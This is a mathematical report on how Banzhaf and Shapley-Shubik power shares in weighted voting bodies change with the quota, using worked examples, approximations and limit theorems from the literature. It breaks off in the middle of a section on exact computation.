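# How Banzhaf power shares respond to the quota and the weights of a weighted voting body

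## Weights, quotas and two ways of measuring power

A weighted voting body is an assembly whose members do not all cast the same number of votes. A familiar example is a shareholders' meeting, where a holder of a thousand shares casts a thousand votes. In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), a country's votes depend mostly on its subscription, the money it pays in. For decades, the larger states of the European Union cast more votes in its Council of Ministers than the smaller ones. The number of votes a member casts is its *weight*, usually given as a share of all votes. The number of votes needed to pass a proposal is the *quota*. A quota well above half of all votes, such as 85%, is a *supermajority*.

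A voter's share of the power can differ from its share of the votes. *Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (Oren, Filmus and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a parliament that passes bills by simple majority and has two parties with 50 seats each and one with 20. Any two parties are needed to pass a bill, so all three have equal power. Commentators often treat weight and power as the same. When the United States had about 18% of the votes in the IMF, they commonly credited it with 18% of the voting power, as Leech (2002) observes in *An Empirical Comparison of the Performance of Classical Power Indices*.

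If the quota in that parliament rises from 61 votes to 71, about 59% of the total, the small party loses all its power. It and one large party together have only 70 seats, so a bill now needs both large parties, and with both it passes without the small party. The small party's share of the power falls from a third to zero, although every party has the same number of seats as before. Political scientists measure such shifts with two indices, the Banzhaf index and the Shapley-Shubik index. In large bodies, a modest change in the quota can change Banzhaf shares a great deal, while Shapley-Shubik shares usually change much less.

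### Critical members

Standard theory allows a member to vote yes or no and leaves abstention out. Any set of members who vote yes is a *coalition*. The word suggests a pact where none need exist, and Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, avoid it for that reason, but most of the literature uses it. A coalition wins if its weight is at least the quota. A member of a winning coalition is *critical* if its switch from yes to no would turn that coalition into a losing one. For a coalition $S$ with total weight $w(S)$ and a quota $q$, member $i$ with weight $w_i$ is critical when

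$$w(S) \ge q \quad\text{and}\quad w(S) - w_i < q.$$

A member that is never critical is called a *dummy*, and its votes give it no power. Luxembourg was a dummy in the Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. The quota was 12 out of 17. The other five states all had even numbers of votes, so no group of them could total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have mattered. With a quota of 13, Luxembourg would have been critical just as often as Belgium, despite having half as many votes.

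### The Banzhaf measure and the Banzhaf share

Suppose that all the other members vote yes or no independently, each with probability one half, as if they were tossing coins. The probability that member $i$'s vote then decides the outcome is its *absolute Banzhaf measure*, $\psi_i$. In a body of $n$ members the others can divide in $2^{n-1}$ ways, all equally probable. So if $\eta_i$ is the number of winning coalitions in which $i$ is critical,

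$$\psi_i = \frac{\eta_i}{2^{n-1}}.$$

*Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) uses a shortcut for the count. Let $\omega$ be the number of winning coalitions and $\omega_i$ the number that include $i$. Each of the $\omega - \omega_i$ winning coalitions without $i$ still wins when $i$ joins it, and $i$ is not critical in the enlarged coalition. Subtracting these enlarged coalitions from $\omega_i$ gives the number of coalitions in which $i$ is critical, $\eta_i = \omega_i - (\omega - \omega_i) = 2\omega_i - \omega$.

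The idea goes back to Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist and psychiatrist, who published it in 1946 with the newly founded United Nations in mind. Penrose started with how often a member is on the winning side, which even a dummy is half the time by luck. Luxembourg, a dummy in the 1958 Council, agreed with the outcome in 32 of the 64 ways the Council could divide, while France agreed with it in 42. Penrose therefore counted only the excess over one half as power, and this excess is always half of $\psi$. In a 1952 booklet he doubled it, which for France gives $2 \times 42/64 - 1 = 5/16$, the probability that France's vote was decisive.

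Few political scientists noticed. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who did not know Penrose's work, arrived at much the same idea while criticising weighted voting in American legislatures. As Felsenthal and Machover (2004) recount in *Voting Power Measurement*, Banzhaf's paper of that year offered only a raw count, the number of voting combinations in which a legislator could change the result, because what interested him was the ratio between one legislator's count and another's. Later authors (Felsenthal and Machover could not establish who did it first) divided each count by the total, and so obtained the *Banzhaf share*:

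$$\beta_i = \frac{\psi_i}{\psi_1 + \dots + \psi_n} = \frac{\eta_i}{\eta_1 + \dots + \eta_n}.$$

Banzhaf shares add up to 100%, so they are easy to compare with vote shares, but they don't show how often a member's vote matters or how often proposals pass. In 1971 the sociologist James Coleman proposed measuring how often proposals pass by the fraction of all possible coalitions that win, $\omega/2^n$. He called this the power of a collectivity to act, shortened here to *power to act*. Coleman also separated a member's power to block proposals from its power to get them passed. The power to prevent action is the probability that a member is critical given that the proposal passes, $\eta_i/\omega$, and the power to initiate action is the probability that it is critical given that the proposal fails, $\eta_i/(2^n - \omega)$. The absolute Banzhaf measure combines these two powers into one number.

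### The Shapley-Shubik share

Eleven years before Banzhaf, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik took a different approach. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Shubik (1954) applied to committees a general rule from game theory for valuing each player's position in a game. They also described the result informally, in an account that Straffin (1988) quotes in *The Shapley—Shubik and Banzhaf power indices as probabilities*. The members who favour a bill vote for it one after another, in random order. The bill passes as soon as the running total reaches the quota, and the member who voted last gets all the credit. Shapley and Shubik suggested reading the order as one of enthusiasm, with the keenest supporters first, so it need not be the order of actual voting.

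When members join one at a time, the member whose weight makes the total reach the quota is *pivotal*. A member's *Shapley-Shubik share*, $\varphi_i$, is the fraction of all $n!$ orderings in which it is pivotal. Every ordering has exactly one pivotal member, so the shares add up to 100% without being divided by their sum.

Listing orderings is tedious, and there is no need to do it, because a member is pivotal in an ordering precisely when it is critical in the coalition made up of itself and everyone ahead of it. If $t$ members stand ahead of it, they can line up in $t!$ ways and the rest can follow in $(n-t-1)!$ ways. Each coalition in which $i$ is critical therefore adds

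$$\frac{t!\,(n-t-1)!}{n!}$$

to $i$'s Shapley-Shubik share, where $t$ is the number of *other* members in the coalition. This is the only difference between the two calculations. Both run over the same critical cases, and the Banzhaf count gives each of them the same value, while the Shapley-Shubik count gives much more to very small and very large coalitions than to middling ones. In a body of ten, a member critical in the coalition of all ten earns 1/10 from it, and a member critical in a coalition of five earns 1/1260.

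A member's Shapley-Shubik share is the probability that its vote decides the outcome when the number of other supporters is drawn at random, with every number from none to all equally likely, and a random set of that size is then chosen. The Banzhaf measure instead treats each vote as a coin toss, so near-unanimity is rare except in small bodies.

### One body at five quotas

In this example, four members, A, B, C and D, have 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes. They have ten votes in total and can form 16 coalitions, counting the empty one. Only quotas of 6 to 10 matter, since a quota of 5 or less would let two opposed camps both win. These are the coalitions that win at quota 6, with their critical members at quotas 6 and 7.

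| Coalition | Votes | Critical at quota 6 | Critical at quota 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C | 6 | A, C | (loses) |
| A, B, C | 9 | A | A, B |
| A, B, D | 8 | A, B | A, B |
| A, C, D | 7 | A, C | A, C, D |
| B, C, D | 6 | B, C, D | (loses) |
| A, B, C, D | 10 | none | A |

At quota 6, A is critical in 5 coalitions, B and C in 3 each, and D in 1, so the Banzhaf shares are 5/12, 3/12, 3/12 and 1/12. The Shapley-Shubik formula gives a critical place a value of 1/12 in a coalition of two or three members and 1/4 in the coalition of all four. Nobody is critical in the coalition of all four at this quota, so every critical place is worth 1/12 and the two indices agree exactly.

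At quota 7, A, B, C and D are critical in 5, 3, 1 and 1 coalitions, so their Banzhaf shares are 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. A is now critical even when everybody votes yes, because the other three have only six votes between them. The Shapley-Shubik index gives this case three times the weight of each of the others. A therefore gets four twelfths from the smaller coalitions and three twelfths from the largest, 58.3% in total. B gets three twelfths, and C and D get one twelfth each.

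The same procedure at the higher quotas gives the rest of the picture. Each cell lists A, B, C and D in that order.

| Quota | Winning coalitions (of 16) | Absolute Banzhaf measure, % | Banzhaf share, % | Shapley-Shubik share, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 62.5, 37.5, 37.5, 12.5 | 41.7, 25, 25, 8.3 | 41.7, 25, 25, 8.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 62.5, 37.5, 12.5, 12.5 | 50, 30, 10, 10 | 58.3, 25, 8.3, 8.3 |
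| 8 | 3 | 37.5, 37.5, 12.5, 12.5 | 37.5, 37.5, 12.5, 12.5 | 41.7, 41.7, 8.3, 8.3 |
| 9 | 2 | 25, 25, 25, 0 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3, 0 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3, 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 12.5, 12.5, 12.5, 12.5 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |

D's Banzhaf share changes the most erratically. It rises from 8.3% to 12.5% as the quota goes from 6 to 8, falls to zero at 9, and jumps to 25% at 10, where the body needs unanimity and every member has a veto. D has no power at 9 because the other three members meet the quota exactly without it, and no coalition that lacks one of them can meet it.

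Raising the quota from 6 to 7 increases A's Banzhaf share from 41.7% to 50%, but A is critical in five coalitions at both quotas, and the probability that its vote decides the outcome stays at 62.5%. Its share grows only because the number of coalitions in which C is critical falls from three to one. A does gain a veto, since it is critical in all five winning coalitions at quota 7, compared with five of seven at quota 6, but its power to initiate action falls from 5/9 to 5/11. Felsenthal and Machover warn generally that Banzhaf shares are safe only for comparing members under the same rule. Finding out whether a reform has made a particular member more or less powerful requires the absolute measure. The difference between the two measures is clearest for D, whose share triples between quota 6 and quota 10 while its chance of casting the deciding vote is one in eight at both.

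In this body, the Shapley-Shubik shares are more volatile than the Banzhaf shares. When the quota rises from 6 to 7, 15 percentage points of Banzhaf share move between members, against 16.7 points of Shapley-Shubik share. The figures are 12.5 and 16.7 from 7 to 8, 20.8 and 25 from 8 to 9, and 25 for both at the last one-vote step. The differences are slight, but none favours the usual generalisation that Banzhaf shares react more strongly to the quota, which describes a tendency of larger bodies. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) reports "striking differences" between the indices in voting bodies where the number of small voters grows without limit. Those results are a poor guide to a body with only four members.

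Each member's Shapley-Shubik share in the table peaks at a different quota: A's at 7, B's at 8, C's at 9 and D's at 10. Each of these quotas is the total number of votes minus the member's own weight, plus one, which is the lowest quota at which the others cannot pass anything without that member. Zick, Skopalik and Elkind (2011) proved in *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota* that no other quota gives the member a larger Shapley-Shubik share, whatever the weights. The Banzhaf shares in the table peak at the same quotas, but the proof does not cover them.

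### Why reformers reach for the quota

Weights are usually hard for a reformer to change. Zick and colleagues point out that they reflect what a member has contributed, in money or shares, or the size of the electorate it represents, and that a legislature can far more easily raise the threshold for some class of decisions from 51% to 66%. According to Oren and colleagues, critics of the balance of power in the EU Council argued for a different quota as an alternative to new weights. A new quota can disadvantage a particular member even though it looks neutral because it names no one. Zick and colleagues credit *Manipulating the Quota in Weighted Voting Games* (Zuckerman, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2008) with showing that whoever sets the quota can quickly work out whether some value of it would reduce a given member to a dummy.

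Accidental bias is probably a more common danger than deliberate manipulation. Shapley and Shubik gave as a reason for having an index that people who revise a voting system can seldom foresee the effect except roughly, and the mathematics may hide a bias "unsuspected and unintended" by them. Published vote shares don't reveal this bias. In the body of four, they are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% at every quota from 6 to 10, but the member with 10% of the votes has no power at a quota of 9 and as much as the member with 40% at a quota of 10.

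## Why the quota moves Banzhaf shares more than Shapley-Shubik shares

Suppose that everyone except member $i$ has voted, and that the yes votes have a combined weight of $x$, with all weights measured as shares of the total. Member $i$ is critical if $x$ is below the quota and $x + w_i$ reaches it. This is true for every quota above $x$ and up to $x + w_i$, a range as long as the member's own weight. A member with 20% of the votes is therefore critical over a fifth of the range of possible quotas, however the others have voted.

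The absolute Banzhaf measure and the Shapley-Shubik share differ only in the probability they attach to each way in which the others can vote. Since each way contributes the same length, those probabilities drop out when one also averages over the quota:

$$\int_0^1 \psi_i(q)\,dq \;=\; w_i \;=\; \int_0^1 \varphi_i(q)\,dq .$$

The Shapley-Shubik half of this result holds for any weights and any number of members. Jelnov and Tauman (2013), in *Voting Power and Proportional Representation of Voters*, credit it to a 1961 paper by Shapley.

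The body of four with 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes provides a check. Quotas of 5 down to 1 give the same figures as quotas of 6 up to 10, so the five quotas in the earlier table are enough. Across those five, the members' absolute Banzhaf measures average 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which are exactly their vote shares. Their Shapley-Shubik shares have the same averages.

Banzhaf *shares* don't have this property, because each absolute measure is divided by the sum of them all, and that sum changes with the quota. In the body of four, the absolute measures add up to 150% at a quota of 6 and to 50% at a quota of 10. Averaged over the possible quotas, the members' Banzhaf shares are 37.5%, 30.2%, 21.2% and 11.2%, which favours the small members a little.

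Neither absolute measure can therefore exceed a member's weight at every quota. For each member, both measures have a fixed total across all quotas. In large bodies, the Shapley-Shubik index spreads that total almost evenly, while the absolute Banzhaf measure concentrates it around a quota of 50%.

### One probability of a yes vote, or all of them

Let each of the other members vote yes independently with the same probability $p$, and write $\psi_i(q;p)$ for the probability that member $i$ is then critical. The absolute Banzhaf measure is the case $p = \tfrac12$. Under a general $p$, a particular coalition of $t$ of the others forms with probability $p^t(1-p)^{n-t-1}$. Averaging this over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1, each equally likely, gives

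$$\int_0^1 p^t(1-p)^{n-t-1}\,dp = \frac{t!\,(n-t-1)!}{n!},$$

which is exactly the value that the Shapley-Shubik formula gives to a critical place in that coalition. Hence

$$\varphi_i(q) = \int_0^1 \psi_i(q;p)\,dp .$$

The game theorist Guillermo Owen derived this identity in the 1970s, and Straffin gave the usual interpretation, that members share an unknown inclination towards the proposal. The choice of measure depends partly on whether it is reasonable to assume an inclination of exactly one half for a real assembly, but the arithmetic below does not.

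For a given $p$, the total yes vote averages $p$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)\sum w_j^2}$. In a body of 100 equal members who vote by coin toss, the average yes vote is 50% and the standard deviation is 5 points. A quota of 85% is then seven standard deviations above the average, and the chance that a given member decides the outcome is about one in three trillion. But if $p$ is 85%, the vote is usually close to the quota. As $p$ rises from 0 to 1, the likely range of the yes vote moves from 0 to 100% and passes over each quota once. A Shapley-Shubik share depends little on the quota because it averages over all values of $p$, which always include some that make the vote close.

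You can also see this without using the probability of a yes vote. Suppose each member is a segment as long as its weight, and the segments are laid end to end in random order to fill the line from 0 to 1. The pivotal member is the one whose segment covers the point $q$. If the segments are short and $q$ is well inside the line, a segment twice as long covers $q$ about twice as often, whether $q$ is 50% or 85%. Length stops mattering close to the ends. For example, the last segment covers the points just below 1, and each member is equally likely to come last.

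The Banzhaf measure fixes each member's probability of voting yes at one half, so the distribution of the yes vote stays centred on 50%. As the quota rises, it moves into the tail of that distribution, and the absolute measures of all members fall. Banzhaf shares change because the measures of members with unequal weights fall at different rates. In the body of 100 equal members, the measures fall in proportion, so the shares stay the same.

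### Quotas near half of the votes

The following calculation estimates the size of this effect in a body of many small members. It is original to this report, relies on a normal approximation and is not a theorem. Let $\sigma = \tfrac12\sqrt{\sum w_j^2}$ be the standard deviation of the total yes vote when members vote by coin toss, $f$ the normal density with mean $\tfrac12$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and $d = q - \tfrac12$.

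Member $i$ is critical when the others' yes vote falls in the window from $q - w_i$ to $q$. The others' yes vote averages $(1-w_i)/2$, and the centre of the window is $q - w_i/2$, so the distance between them is $d = q - 1/2$ for every member. To a first approximation, a member's power is therefore the width of its window times the height of the density curve at the quota, $w_i f(q)$. This approximation needs two corrections.

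The curve bends within the window, so its average height over a width of $w_i$ is $f + \tfrac{w_i^2}{24}f''$. This is above $f$ in the tail, where the curve is convex, and below $f$ near the centre.

The others' vote also varies less than the total vote because it excludes member $i$'s coin toss, so its variance is $\sigma^2 - w_i^2/4$. Reducing the variance of a normal curve by a small amount $v$ changes its height by about $-\tfrac{v}{2}f''$, which here is $-\tfrac{w_i^2}{8}f''$.

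The second correction is three times the first and has the opposite sign, so the net change is $-\tfrac{w_i^2}{12}f''$. For a normal curve $f'' = f\,(d^2/\sigma^2 - 1)/\sigma^2$, which gives

$$\psi_i \approx w_i\, f(q)\left[1 + \frac{w_i^2}{12\sigma^2}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\right].$$

The factor $f(q)$ is common to all members and cancels when one computes shares. So does the error of the normal curve itself, very nearly. What survives is the term in brackets, which grows with the square of a member's weight. Dividing by the sum over all members gives

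$$\beta_i \approx w_i\left[1 + \frac{w_i^2 - \sum_j w_j^3}{12\sigma^2}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{\sigma^2}\right)\right].$$

Call a member large if its squared weight exceeds $\sum_j w_j^3$. A large member's Banzhaf share is above its weight when the quota is within one standard deviation of 50%, and below its weight when the quota is farther out. The correction to the weight is zero at exactly one standard deviation, which makes that quota attractive to designers who want power to match weight.

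The Banzhaf index treats each vote as a fair coin toss, so a yes vote well above 50% is unlikely and happens mostly when the heaviest members vote yes. Whether the heaviest member is critical depends only on the other members' votes. Their combined yes vote varies less than the whole body's, so it is less likely to come near a high quota. When the quota is near 50%, the smaller variation makes the heaviest member more likely to be critical, because it keeps the others' vote close to an even split.

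At a quota of one half, the leading term $w_i f(q)$ becomes $w_i\sqrt{2/(\pi\sum w_j^2)}$, the approximation Penrose published in 1952. In *L S Penrose's limit theorem* (2003), Lindner and Machover refine it by leaving the member's own weight out of the sum of squares, which corrects for variance but not for the window.

Small bodies follow the same general pattern when averaged over many sets of weights. Boratyn and colleagues drew 65,536 random sets of weights each for bodies of three, six and nine members. Near a 50% quota, the largest member's average Banzhaf share is well above its average weight, while the other members' shares are below theirs. The largest member's share then falls steadily as the quota rises, until all $n$ members have a share of $1/n$. For three members, the averages can be calculated from the probabilities that Boratyn and colleagues derive for the five possible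 kinds of body. The largest member has 61% of the votes on average, and its average Banzhaf share is 83% at a bare majority, 70% at a two-thirds quota and 33% at unanimity. For any single set of weights, the shares change far less smoothly with the quota, in a way Boratyn and colleagues call "highly erratic".

### Quotas far above half

The formula above suits quotas within a few standard deviations of 50%, but a fixed supermajority moves out of that range as a body grows. An 85% quota is seven standard deviations from 50% with 100 equal members and seventy with 10,000. The distortion of shares doesn't fade as individual weights shrink. The size of the correction depends on $w_i d/\sigma^2$, and in a body whose members are of similar size, $w_i$ and $\sigma^2$ both shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so their ratio stays the same.

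Statisticians estimate such remote probabilities by *exponential tilting*: they load the coins so that the rare event becomes the typical one, and then correct for the loading. The application to Banzhaf power is again a calculation made here, and turning it into a proof would require a limit theorem for the loaded votes. Let member $j$ vote yes with probability

$$p_j = \frac{e^{\lambda w_j}}{1+e^{\lambda w_j}},$$

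and choose $\lambda$ so that the expected yes vote, $\sum_j w_j p_j$, equals the quota. At a quota of 50%, $\lambda$ is zero and the coins are fair. As the quota rises, $\lambda$ rises too, and the heavier members lean more strongly towards yes.

With fair coins, every coalition of the others has probability $2^{-(n-1)}$. With loaded coins, a coalition with yes weight $x$ has probability $e^{\lambda x}/\prod_{j\ne i}(1+e^{\lambda w_j})$. To get from the loaded probability back to the fair one, one multiplies by $e^{-\lambda x}\prod_{j\neq i}(1+e^{\lambda w_j})$ and divides by $2^{n-1}$. The loaded vote centres on the quota, so within member $i$'s window all values of $x$ are about equally likely, and only the factor $e^{-\lambda x}$ varies there. The product omits member $i$, which leaves a factor of $1/(1+e^{\lambda w_i})$ relative to the product over all members. Therefore

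$$\psi_i \;\propto\; \frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda w_i}}\int_{q-w_i}^{q} e^{-\lambda x}\,dx \;\propto\; \frac{e^{\lambda w_i}-1}{e^{\lambda w_i}+1} \;=\; \tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda w_i}{2}\right).$$

The hyperbolic tangent is close to a straight line for small arguments and flattens out at 1 for large ones. Power is therefore proportional to weight when $\lambda$ is small and the same for every member when $\lambda$ is very large. As the quota rises from 50% to unanimity, the Banzhaf shares of a large body move continuously from the members' weights to equality.

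The last expression also equals $2p_i - 1$. By the counting shortcut given earlier, member $i$ is critical in $2\omega_i - \omega$ coalitions, where $\omega$ is the number of winning coalitions and $\omega_i$ is the number of those that include $i$. Dividing by $\omega$ shows that Banzhaf power is proportional to $2\omega_i/\omega - 1$. In a large body at a high quota, the fraction $\omega_i/\omega$ is $p_i$. Nearly every member belongs to most winning coalitions, because a coalition can win only if little weight is left outside it, so a heavy member cannot belong to many more of them than a light one.

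The effect is easiest to see in a body with equally many members of weight 2 and weight 1. At an 85% quota, each pair of one heavy and one light member must supply 2.55 of its 3 votes on average. The tilt that achieves this, counting weights in votes, is $e^\lambda = 3$: the heavy member then votes yes with probability $9/10$ and the light one with probability $3/4$, and $2 \times 0.9 + 0.75 = 2.55$. Their powers are in the ratio

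$$\frac{2\times 0.9-1}{2\times 0.75-1} = \frac{0.8}{0.5} = 1.6 .$$

At an 85% quota, a member with twice the votes of another has only 1.6 times the Banzhaf power, however many members there are. The ratio at any quota is $2/(1+T^2)$, where $T = \tanh(\lambda/2)$ depends on the quota through $q = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{T}{6} + \tfrac{2T}{3(1+T^2)}$. The ratio is 2 at a 50% quota, 1.88 at 70%, 1.45 at 90%, 1.26 at 95% and 1 at unanimity. The Shapley-Shubik ratio tends to 2 at every quota between 50% and 100% as the number of members grows.

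These results are limits, and a designer needs to know whether they apply to bodies of ordinary size. The table gives exact figures for a body of ten two-vote members and ten one-vote members. The last two columns show the power of a two-vote member divided by that of a one-vote member.

| Votes needed, of 30 | Chance that a two-vote member decides | Banzhaf ratio | Shapley-Shubik ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
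| 16 | 22.6% | 2.04 | 2.07 |
| 21 | 6.7% | 1.94 | 2.07 |
| 26 | 0.16% | 1.62 | 2.00 |
| 27 | 0.05% | 1.52 | 2.26 |
| 28 | 0.012% | 1.39 | 1.71 |
| 29 | 0.002% | 1.22 | 3.22 |
| 30 | 0.0002% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Raising the requirement from 16 to 26 votes moves 5.3 percentage points of Banzhaf share from the two-vote members to the one-vote members, but only 0.8 points of Shapley-Shubik share. Because votes come in whole numbers, the formulas treat a requirement of 26 votes as 25.5 out of 30, which is exactly 85%. At that quota, the limiting ratio is 1.6 and the exact ratio is 1.62. The normal approximation is correct to two decimals at 16 votes (2.04) and 21 votes (1.94), but at 26 votes it gives 1.67, which is 0.05 too high.

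The table also shows that the Shapley-Shubik ratio is less steady than the Banzhaf ratio when the quota is within a few votes of unanimity. At 29 votes, each two-vote member can block a proposal alone, but a one-vote member cannot. That veto matters in the orderings where nearly everybody has already voted yes, which the Shapley-Shubik index counts heavily. At 30 votes everyone has a veto, so the difference disappears.

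Hardly any proposals would pass at quotas this high if members voted by tossing coins. Boratyn and colleagues prove that the power to act, the fraction of coalitions that win, is at most $\exp\!\big(-2(q-\tfrac12)^2/\sum w_j^2\big)$ for any quota of at least one half. For the twenty members at a quota of 26 votes, this bound is 0.8% and the actual fraction is 0.09%. Banzhaf *shares* at high quotas are therefore ratios between very small probabilities, and the measure reflects the fall in everyone's power much more than the change in how that power is divided.

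### The limit theorems

Theorems about large bodies are the rigorous counterpart of these calculations. Abraham Neyman proved the main one for the Shapley-Shubik index in 1982. The result is about adding up randomly ordered weights until they pass a given point, which is the picture of segments on a line. Kurz (2018), in *Approximating power by weights*, restates it as follows. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there are constants $\delta$ and $K$ such that, if the largest weight $\Delta$ is below $\delta$ and the quota lies between $K\Delta$ and $1-K\Delta$, then

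$$\sum_i |\varphi_i - w_i| < \varepsilon .$$

So in a body without large members, the Shapley-Shubik shares are close to the weights unless the quota is within some multiple of the largest weight from either end of its range. In the twenty-member body, the largest weight is 6.7%, and the shares begin to depart from the weights when the quota is within about twice that of 100%.

Some condition of this kind is unavoidable because many different sets of weights produce the same list of winning coalitions, and an index that depends only on that list must give them all the same shares. Kurz (2018), in *A note on limit results for the Penrose-Banzhaf index*, points out that for any such index, any quota and any number of members above one, some set of weights differs from the power shares by at least a third in total.

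Neyman's proof doesn't give values for $\delta$ and $K$. Kurz conjectures an explicit bound, $5\Delta/\min\{q, 1-q\}$, on the total gap between Shapley-Shubik shares and weights, and has checked it for all weighted bodies with up to nine members. The bound would be too loose to reassure a designer, since it allows a total gap of 33 percentage points when the largest weight is 1% and the quota is 85%. Averages over random weights give a better idea of typical accuracy. Jelnov and Tauman prove that if all divisions of the votes are equally likely, the expected ratio of a member's Shapley-Shubik share to its weight approaches 1 as the number of members $n$ grows, with an error of order $1/n$, at any fixed quota of at least 50% and below 100%. At a 50% quota, the expected ratio already exceeds 0.9 with ten members. They add that the result fails for the Banzhaf measure.

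Penrose made the corresponding claim for the Banzhaf measure. When the quota is half the votes and the number of members grows, the ratio between two members' powers should approach the ratio between their weights. Penrose only outlined an argument. Lindner and Machover proved the claim for bodies whose weights take finitely many whole-number values, provided that the values occurring infinitely often have no common divisor greater than 1.

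The condition on divisors excludes cases like Luxembourg's. If one member has a small weight and $n$ others each have the same larger weight, then at a quota of one half the small member is a dummy when $n$ is odd and as powerful as any other member when $n$ is even. As $n$ grows, the ratio of its power to another member's alternates between 0 and 1 and never converges to the ratio of their weights.

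Lindner and Machover regarded such cases as contrived exceptions, and their evidence from real institutions seemed to support them at other quotas too. Under the Treaty of Nice's voting rule for an EU Council of 27 members, every country's Banzhaf share was within 10% of its weight. Under an alternative rule with a quota nearer to half, every Banzhaf share was within 1%. The Shapley-Shubik shares were within 5% under both rules. They conjectured that, for a quota drawn at random between 0 and 1 and weights drawn from some reasonable distribution, the ratio of powers would converge to the ratio of weights with probability 1 for both indices.

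Chang, Chua and Machover (2006), in *L S Penrose's Limit Theorem*, tested the conjecture by simulation. The Shapley-Shubik index behaved as predicted at every quota below 100%, but the Banzhaf index did so only at 50%. Lindner and Owen (2007), in *Cases where the Penrose limit theorem does not hold*, gave counterexamples for quotas other than 50% and analytically proved one that had appeared in those simulations. *Ready for the design of voting rules?* (2014) still conjectured that the Banzhaf limit holds at any quota for bodies in which each individual weight vanishes and each type of member keeps a share of the total.

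A body with equally many members of weights 2 and 1 satisfies both of those conditions and refutes the conjecture. Kurz used this body to show that there is little scope for a Banzhaf limit theorem at quotas away from 50%. In the limit of many members, the total gap between Banzhaf shares and weights rises from 0 at a 50% quota to $\tfrac13$ at unanimity. Kurz found this increase numerically, without a rigorous proof, and remarked that convergence is slow and that standard error bounds are too weak to determine the gap analytically. The tilting calculation gives the gap as $\tfrac{4T^2}{3(3+T^2)}$, with $T$ as above, which is 0.103 at an 85% quota. At the same quota, a curve that Kurz found to resemble the numerical results, $\tfrac83|q-\tfrac12|^3$, gives 0.114.

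Tilting also explains why the Banzhaf half of the conjecture fails even with random weights. For unequal weights, the ratio $\tanh(\lambda w_i/2)/\tanh(\lambda w_j/2)$ equals $w_i/w_j$ only if $\lambda$ is zero, that is, if the quota is exactly one half. A quota drawn at random from a continuous range has probability zero of taking that value. If the calculation is right, Banzhaf ratios converge to weight ratios only in exceptional cases. The Nice figures are consistent with this, since a gap of up to 10% at a quota well above half is the kind of moderate departure that the formulas predict.

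Even at a 50% quota, a member's Banzhaf share can be far from its share of the votes. Kurz considers one member with $2n^2$ votes facing $2n^3$ members with one vote each, under simple majority. As $n$ grows, the large member's share of the votes, $1/(n+1)$, tends to zero, while its Banzhaf share tends to 100%. With $n = 11$, it has 242 of the 2,904 votes, or one twelfth. If the 2,662 small members vote by coin toss, the standard deviation of their yes vote is only about 26 votes, so the large member's 242 votes almost always decide the outcome, and its Banzhaf share exceeds 99.9%.

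Such failures can occur even without a single dominant member, as another of Kurz's examples shows. It gives $2n+1$ members $2n^2$ votes each and $2n^3$ members one vote each, again with a quota of one half. For $n = 11$, 23 members have 242 votes each, less than 3% of the total, and 2,662 members have one vote each, together about 32%. Since 23 is odd, the large members can split no more evenly than 12 to 11, and the small members then need a lead of 242 votes among themselves to offset the difference. If every member votes by coin toss, such a lead almost never occurs, so the small members' combined Banzhaf share is below 0.01%. By Neyman's theorem, their combined Shapley-Shubik share in the same sequence of bodies approaches their share of the votes, about a third, as $n$ grows.

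Both examples depend on the largest weight being much greater than the smallest. Kurz conjectures that at a 50% quota the total gap between Banzhaf shares and weights is at most a constant times the largest weight times the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. The numerical evidence comes from bodies of up to 1,000 members with two different weights. If the conjecture holds, a body with small and fairly similar weights can count on Banzhaf shares close to its weights at a simple majority, but not at any other quota.

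In shareholder meetings, the two indices can agree or differ widely. Leech (2010), in *Power Indices in Large Voting Bodies*, calculated both for two companies listed in London. Aurora's largest shareholder had 2.9% of the votes and a share of 3.0% on both indices. In Conder Group, a shareholder with 35% of the votes had a Banzhaf share of 92% and a Shapley-Shubik share of 51%. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) finds the same disagreement wherever a body has a few powerful members and many weak ones. The IMF, where the United States is the dominant member, fits this description.

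## Calculating power over a range of quotas

Most real bodies are small enough for exact figures, and one calculation can cover every possible quota. *Computing Power Indices for Large Voting Games* (Leech, 2002) puts the practical limit for checking coalitions one by one at about 30 members, who can form a billion coalitions. A faster method counts coalitions with the same total weight together, because whether a coalition wins depends only on that total.

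The 1958 Council of Ministers, with weights of 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 and 1, is small enough to check by hand.

### One table for every quota

The weights must first be whole numbers. Vote counts usually are, and multiplying by a common denominator removes any fractions. Rounding can distort the power shares. For example, the Council's weights in units of two votes are 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0.5. Rounding Luxembourg's 0.5 down to 0 makes it a dummy at every quota, while rounding it up to 1 gives it the same power as Belgium at every quota.

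The next step is to find $c(x)$, the number of coalitions with total weight $x$, for every $x$ from 0 to the sum of all votes, $C$. At the start there is only the empty coalition, so $c(0)=1$ and the other counts are zero. The calculation then adds the members one at a time. Each existing coalition can stay as it is or take in the new member, so a new member of weight $w$ changes $c(x)$ to $c(x)+c(x-w)$. For the Council, the counts for totals from 0 to 17 are 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 64.

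To see how often member $i$ is critical, one needs the same count for the other members alone, $d_i(x)$. A coalition with total $x$ either leaves $i$ out or consists of $i$ and a coalition of the others with total $x-w_i$. Therefore

$$d_i(x) = c(x) - d_i(x-w_i),$$

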